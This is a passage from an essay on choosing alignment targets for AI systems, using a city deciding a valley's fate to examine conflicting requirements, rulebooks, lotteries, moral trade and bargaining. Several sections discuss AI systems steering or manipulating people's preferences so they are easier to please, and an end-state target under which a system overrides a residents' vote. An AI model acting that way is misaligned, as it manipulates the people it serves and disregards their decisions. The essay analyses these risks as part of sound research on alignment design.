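However, the experimenters told the AI to persuade, and they measured opinions about policy, not basic values. The results show what AI systems can do when instructed, but provide little evidence about whether a system trained to satisfy people would learn to change their preferences. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and may have been easier to persuade than people who never agreed to the conversation.

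*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews large studies from 2025 that also found information persuasive. In these studies, factual detail did more to persuade people than a bigger model or a personalised message, and AI systems swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting facts and evidence. However, a 2024 study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If the 2025 finding on personalisation is right, an AI system doesn't need to know someone well to change their mind.

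### Following preferences as they change

Some people propose that an AI system should update its goals as people's preferences change, which they call "dynamic alignment", rather than keep to whatever people wanted when it was trained, which they call "static alignment". They argue mainly that moral views have improved over time and may keep improving. A statically aligned system would hold later generations back, and would have a reason to withhold information that might change their minds. A dynamically aligned system should also be easier to correct, because it has to accept new instructions to do its job.

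The objection to static alignment is a good one, and it is about the same lock-in that initial reward produces. But dynamic alignment resembles real-time reward, so it gives a system that plans ahead a reason to make people easier to please. A system could instead follow people's present wishes without planning for their future ones. Such a system, which optimizes myopic reward, would spare Bob but still serve clickbait.

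A person's present wishes may also conflict. Suppose someone resolves at New Year to exercise every day, but late one night in January she wants only to go to bed. If the system always follows her strongest current wish, there was no point in telling it about the resolution. It could ask her which wish to follow, but her answer at bedtime may differ from the one she would have given at New Year. It would also have to watch her closely to notice when her wishes change, and anyone trying to manipulate her could use the same information.

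*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, concludes that the right response to a change depends on whether it is arbitrary or reflects new values. It also finds that methods which learn from people's choices are poor at revealing how or why someone changed. A system that relied on such methods might treat a change in values the same way as a careless answer.

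The system could follow only those changes in a person's preferences that it did not cause, but it would then need to estimate how the person would have developed without it, which may be impossible after ten years of daily use. This rule would also exclude changes that people ask for, such as losing the desire to smoke.

The researcher Nora Ammann suggests a different test: whether the influence damages a person's ability to intervene in how their own values change. Under this test, an assistant could argue for fruit instead of chocolate spread at breakfast as long as the person could still refuse, which is a branching requirement.

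Kanwal and Tran would let AI systems influence preferences within limits. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over the whole history, subject to constraints on how it changes her. "Inner coherence" limits conflict among her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. "Reflective endorsement" limits how much she would regret the history, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

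Bob's case shows why these two limits are not enough. Once he is a convinced conspiracy theorist, his wants and values may fit together perfectly, and he regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep beliefs grounded in evidence and to put a bound on manipulation, and Bob's protection would have to come from those constraints. Designers would still need to decide how much influence to allow. Allowing none would amount to the ban on steering in the valley example, and would stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient who had asked it to change how she thinks.

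## Choosing a target when some requirement must give way

Designers may have to weaken requirements that conflict with each other, such as a ban on steering. Before weakening any, they should check that the conflict affects their target. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed impossibility theorems relevant to AI and found that some are too specific, or rest on too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

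### Three tests for a theorem

Three questions help to decide whether a theorem bears on a proposed target:

1. Does the target need a complete ranking of the options, or only a way to tell acceptable choices from unacceptable ones?
2. Does it meet the theorem's premises about comparing people's gains and losses, and about which preferences people may hold?
3. Could the circumstances that produce the conflict arise?

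A target that requires only acceptable choices can be very easy to meet. For example, it might let a city adopt any draft constitution unless everyone prefers some other draft. All three drafts in the majority cycle pass this test, so the cycle doesn't prevent the city from meeting the target. But someone still has to pick a draft, and an AI system that makes many such picks could favour the same side every time.

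Eckersley traces Arrow's theorem partly to a need for incentive compatibility, meaning that nobody should gain by misreporting their preferences, and suggests that AI systems may not have this need. A system that inferred people's preferences from their behaviour would not depend on people reporting them honestly, although people who knew this might change their behaviour to influence the system.

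Some requirements conflict only in certain circumstances. Sen's paradox, for example, does not arise in a city where nobody cares what their neighbours read. But a target for advanced AI has to cover more than present circumstances, because such systems might create new populations or change what people want.

| Result | Complete ranking needed? | Premises about comparisons and preferences | When the conflict arises |
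|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | Yes, though some weaker rankings create oligarchs | Uses only rankings; people may hold any preferences | Three or more options and an awkward mix of rankings |
| Sen's liberal paradox | No, only an option that nothing beats | People may hold any preferences; comparing their strength does not help | People care strongly about each other's private choices |
| McKelvey's theorem | No | Each voter prefers options closer to an ideal point | Every option loses to another, and someone controls the order of votes |
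| Arrhenius's population theorems | No, but gaps in the ranking make the failure milder | Welfare is comparable between people | Choices affect how many people exist |
| Jackson and Yariv's theorem on discounting | Yes, and the same one at every date | People have different discount factors | One plan serves them all over several periods |
| Open options and a permanent choice | No | None | Both requirements apply at once to options that exclude each other |
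| Permanent answer, consent and no steering | No | Some people may never agree | Each answer has an objector who will not change their mind unaided |

The last conflict in the table is a good test of the ways to relax requirements, because it involves no ranking that designers could give up. The city wants (a) to decide permanently whether the valley becomes a reservoir or a reserve, (b) to make no permanent decision while anyone objects, and (c) to keep the AI system from steering anyone's view.

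### Ranking the requirements

Requirements for self-driving cars often conflict. For instance, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a crash. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method from the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Engineers then order the rules by priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a more important rule that it breaks less badly.

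When a car can't comply with a rule, it can still choose the action that violates the rule least, provided the rule measures the degree of violation. A car that has already exceeded 45 km/h can reduce its violation by slowing down if the rule counts the seconds above the limit, but not if the rule only separates compliance from violation. If the car cannot avoid hitting someone, a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies requires it to slow down as much as possible.

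In the valley, the lowest-ranked requirement gives way. Suppose the city ranks (c) first, (a) second and (b) third, measuring (a) by days of delay and (b) by the number of objectors. The system steers nobody and immediately imposes whichever answer has fewer objectors, even if waiting one day would have reduced their number by 10,000, because in a strict ranking no improvement on a lower requirement makes up for any loss on a higher one. If (b) ranks above (a) instead, the system waits, perhaps forever.

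Numerical weights avoid this rigidity. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) covers software that generates programs from requirements, and lets designers rank or weight the requirements they are willing to relax. With weights, 10,000 objectors could justify a day's delay. But the city would have to decide how many objectors justify each day, and residents who want different outcomes may disagree about the number.

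Priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups, such as collision avoidance and passenger comfort, and adjusts the priorities between groups for situations such as dense traffic. An algorithm starts with a default order and repeatedly swaps priorities to fit people's judgments about sample trajectories. The resulting order is only as reliable as those judgments, and people might judge a lane change more consistently than a permanent decision about a valley.

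### Tolerating some violation

The city could keep (a) and (c) but let an answer become permanent when only a limited share of residents object. If there are two answers and each resident objects to at most one, the answer with fewer objectors never has more than half the residents against it. It can have exactly half, so half is the strictest limit that can always be met, and majority rule is the smallest possible relaxation of (b) in this case. With ten answers and residents who each accept only one, even the most popular answer could have 90% of residents against it.

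The city could also tolerate a stated probability of failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the residents will agree unaided within ten years, and the city wants a 90% chance of an answer by then. The system must override the objectors in three-quarters of the cases where the residents still disagree, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Requirement (b) then fails with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

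SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that aim for a stated result instead of the highest possible score, has found that an agent with a correct model of the world can achieve any expected score between the lowest and highest available to it. It does this by choosing at random between the worst and best policies, with the right probabilities. The same applies to a stated probability of reaching an acceptable end state.

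The SatisfIA project warns against using this method because an agent that has to restore the earth's average temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's own algorithm can mix less extreme actions at each step. Many policies reach the stated score, so designers can choose among them based on safety.

A limit on the expected share of residents the system overrides has the same flaw. The system could meet a 10% limit by overriding one resident in ten for certain, or by taking a one in ten chance of overriding everyone. The city should therefore limit the size of a violation as well as its probability. It may also want to ensure that the same people do not lose every time.

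### Limiting a requirement in time or scope

Designers can prepare weaker versions of a requirement in advance. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes software that generates a program from a set of requirements, some of which the program must meet. Each of the others has a list of weaker versions in order of strength, and the software looks for a program that does as well as possible on these.

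If (a) and (c) are hard requirements, the list for (b) could include three versions, in which an objection blocks an answer forever, for ten years, or for one year. The system can guarantee the ten-year version because (a) has no deadline. But a majority that expects to win in year ten has little reason to compromise before then.

The city could instead limit (a) by having each answer expire after 30 years. This would work for the reserve, since the city could still build a dam later. But draining the reservoir after 30 years would not bring back the old valley, so the time limit might mean very little to the reservoir's opponents.

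Limiting the scope of (b) would let only certain people object, such as those whose homes the reservoir would flood. Farmers downstream and people who love the valley's birds would lose their veto, and someone would have to decide who counts as affected.

### Choosing by lottery

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects that reflect their different moral views. They could achieve more by working together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose each person values working alone at 5, joint work on their own project at 10 and joint work on the other's project at 4. A coin toss to choose the joint project then has an expected value of 7 for each, so both prefer it to working alone.

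The residents might agree to a coin toss for the same reason. If each values their preferred answer at 10, the other answer at 0 and endless argument at 3, the toss has an expected value of 5 for everyone. But the losers may object once they see the result. The toss satisfies (b) only if their earlier consent still counts, so it weakens (b) for anyone who wants consent to last until the answer becomes permanent. A resident who values leaving the valley undecided at 6 would refuse the toss.

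An even toss also gives a small minority's choice the same chance as a large majority's, whereas a maximal lottery between two options picks the majority's choice.

Some people dislike deciding everything by a single coin toss, even when the odds are fair. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a donor who cannot decide between a moral view that favours fighting poverty and one that favours helping animals. They doubt that people who want to split a donation between the two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole amount.

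### Letting groups decide separately

The city could also split the valley. One group could dam the upper part while another protects the lower part, as Nozick's communities each follow their own rules. This weakens (a), because the question no longer has a single answer for the whole valley. The split works if each group cares mainly about its own part.

However, a resident who thinks damming any part of the valley is wrong will still object. The dam would also change how much water reaches the reserve, so one group's decision would affect the other. And if the city lets each group decide by majority vote, a minority within a group has the same problem as before.

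### Bargaining and moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul cares mostly about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the exchange makes the world better.

Trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would see the two original donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side, so each prefers the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter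 as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

In the valley, the reserve's supporters might accept the reservoir if the other side paid for a larger reserve elsewhere. If everyone accepted, all three requirements could hold, since people can withdraw an objection without changing their views. But no policy can guarantee a deal, because some residents may refuse any offer. If the city accepts whatever the bargaining produces, it weakens (a) when the talks fail. If the AI system proposes every deal, it may also have many opportunities to steer people, which would weaken (c).

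#### Trust and incentives

Trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria needs to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust, and that he would not have stopped anyway, which is counterfactual trust. Inspections, repeated deals and deposits that people lose if they cheat can help with factual trust. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, but that would still not show what Paul would have done without a contract.

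Payments can encourage bad behaviour as well. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop. Under (b), every resident has a veto, so a resident who likes the reservoir could pretend to hate it until someone paid for their consent. Ord thinks incentives like these could reduce the benefits of moral trade but are unlikely to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good.

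A trade may also look bad to people outside it. Ord expects these harms to be smaller than the benefits if people of all moral views take part. That is less reassuring when it comes to future generations and animals, who cannot take part.

#### What happens without a deal

Bargaining theory offers ways to choose among the deals that benefit everyone. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. With two parties, it maximises

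(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is what a party gets from the deal, d is what it gets without one, and p is its weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this formula to the moral theories that one person finds plausible, with that person's confidence in each theory as its weight.

Suppose the reservoir's supporters and the reserve's supporters each value their own option at 10 and the other at 0. Both sides value a small reservoir with protected slopes at 7. If both value failure to agree at 0, this compromise wins whenever each side has between 30% and 70% of the weight.

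The result changes if the valley stays wild when talks fail. This outcome might be worth 8 to the reserve's supporters and 0 to the reservoir's supporters. The reserve's supporters will no longer accept the compromise on its own, since it gives them only 7. With equal weights, the Nash solution is now a lottery with a one-third chance of the compromise and a two-thirds chance of the full reserve. The reservoir's supporters expect only about 2.3 points, down from 7, although neither side's views about the three plans have changed.

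When the bargaining is between moral theories in one person's head, no real party can leave the negotiation, so someone has to choose what happens if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst outcome by each theory's standards, doing nothing, and following a theory picked at random. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a version that gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to their confidence in it. A city could similarly give every resident an equal budget and let them trade.

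The result also depends on which issues the parties discuss together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of extinction or to support homeless people. She is equally confident in two theories, which score the four combinations as follows:

| Jenny's choices | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
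| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny settles each choice by a separate bargain between the theories, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If one bargain covers both choices, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. A city might likewise do better by negotiating over the valley, taxes and housing together, but it cannot put every future question into one negotiation.

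Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a method that weights each theory's score by how likely the theory is to be right, but in the published version of their paper they call it an open question which method is better.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that some people can now get most of what they want from a modest amount of ordinary goods. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources, which would make these people harder to satisfy.

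### Leaving the question open

If the city leaves the valley undecided, it keeps (b) and (c) and gives up (a). This is reasonable only if the default is safe, meaning the city can live with it for a long time. Leaving the valley undecided is a safe default if the city has plenty of water, but not if it will run out in two years.

Defaults usually favor one side. While the debate continues, the valley stays undammed, which gives the reserve's supporters most of what they want, so they have little reason to end the debate. A temporary limit on new houses and roads in the valley would keep both plans feasible, but it would not remove this advantage.

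Waiting can at least allow time for research, which Eckersley suggests a very capable AI system might do to break a tie. In the valley, it could study whether a smaller dam would be enough. But such research helps only if the residents disagree about facts, and some decisions cannot wait for it. A moving car has to choose the least bad option even when all of them are catastrophic, so Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as infeasible.

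### Who decides which requirement gives way

Suppose 60% of the residents want the reservoir, 40% want the reserve, and they decide to vote on which requirement to weaken. Majority rule would let the 60% drop (b), and a unanimity rule would let the 40% block that, so each group will favour the rule that suits it. A vote on the voting rule raises the same problem, and so on without end.

Asking what wiser versions of the residents would decide does not stop the regress. Forethought lists choices that someone would have to make about the reflection itself, such as how to resolve a person's inconsistencies, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the person may move from their original views. Historical discounting could give later generations a say, but someone would have to adopt that method too.

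Even after a long public debate, developers may still decide which requirement gives way. Censi and colleagues say that national regulations should ideally set the priorities between rules, based on public discourse, and that developers would then resolve any remaining ambiguities. In one example, a car can pass close to an obstacle while staying in its lane, or cross the lane boundary to keep its distance. If the regulations don't rank these two rules, an engineer decides what the car does by adding a priority between them.

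#### Provisional choices

The practical reply is that nobody needs to settle for good who decides. The city can start with a procedure it already has, such as a majority vote in the council, and change it if it works badly. People have always made constitutions this way, since the first assembly to write one had no earlier constitution to give it authority.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already expresses: adding a priority between rules, merging two rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule higher up may reverse one. A city could therefore start with a few priorities and add more as conflicts arise, knowing which amendments only fill gaps and which could overturn earlier decisions.

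This reply fails when a provisional procedure makes an irreversible choice. If the council floods the valley, a later council can change the voting rule but cannot restore what the water destroyed. Suppose there is a 70% chance that residents will remain glad of the reservoir, making it worth 10, and a 30% chance that they will come to see it as a disaster, making it worth −20. Flooding the valley now has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Suppose the city can instead wait until it knows which view will prevail, and flood the valley only if residents will remain glad of it. If water shortages during the wait subtract 2, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.

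Sometimes acting now is better than waiting. If the harm from shortages would be 7, waiting is worth 0, and the city should build now. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if people die for lack of water. A rule against irreversible steps under a provisional procedure would then be impossible to follow.

For choices that are hard to undo, the city could require broader agreement, such as a two-thirds majority in each of two votes held five years apart. That would protect the valley from a narrow majority, but someone would still have to set the threshold and decide which choices count as hard to undo. So the regress is harmless where choices are provisional and later people can correct them, but elsewhere the people who happen to hold power first may decide for everyone after them.

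### Three targets for the same city

The city could give the AI system one of three targets:

- **An end state:** everyone has clean water, and the valley question has a permanent answer.
- **A process alone:** the residents decide about the valley by majority vote, and the system does not steer them.
- **A process with limits on results:** the residents decide in the same way, but nobody may go without clean water, and no decision may take away the residents' power to vote.

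Suppose the residents vote to keep the valley dry, and a drought then threatens the city's supply.

| | End state | Process alone | Process with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | May build the dam despite the vote | Respects the vote, even if the taps run dry | Looks for water elsewhere, and builds the dam only if it finds none |
| What gives way | Consent | Results | Consent, but only when a limit requires it |
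| Which theorems matter | Those about ranking, if the system must compare end states that fall short | Those about voting, rights and guarantees | The same as for a process alone, plus any conflict between the limits and the votes |
| What someone must decide in advance | The full description of the end state | Who votes, and how | Who votes, how, and a short list of limits |

The process with limits handles the drought best, because it respects the vote as long as there is another source of water. Some of the theorems also don't apply to its limits, because a limit like "Nobody may go without clean water" only separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones and does not require a complete ranking of futures.

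But limits can conflict with one another, which is a reason to have few of them. Three limits form only three pairs to check, while 12 form 66. Larger groups can also conflict even when every pair is compatible. Bostrom and colleagues say that a strong proposal for governing advanced AI would ideally meet each of their 12 desiderata to a high degree. They do not claim the list is complete. An AI system that followed it would still need to know which desiderata to sacrifice when it could not meet them all.

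A pass-fail limit also doesn't show which option is best when all of them fail. In a severe drought, the system might have to choose between leaving 100 people without water for a week and leaving 1,000 people without it for a day. The designers could measure how far each option violates the limit, as in a rulebook, but they would then have to weigh the number of people affected against the number of days. They would therefore still need a ranking for the emergencies that the limits were meant to cover.

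The people who write the limits may get them wrong, as Yudkowsky expected to do with a bill of rights, so the residents should be able to amend them. But amending a limit should be harder than passing an ordinary vote about the valley. If a simple majority could suspend the limit on water shortages during a drought, it would not protect anyone the majority was willing to leave without water.
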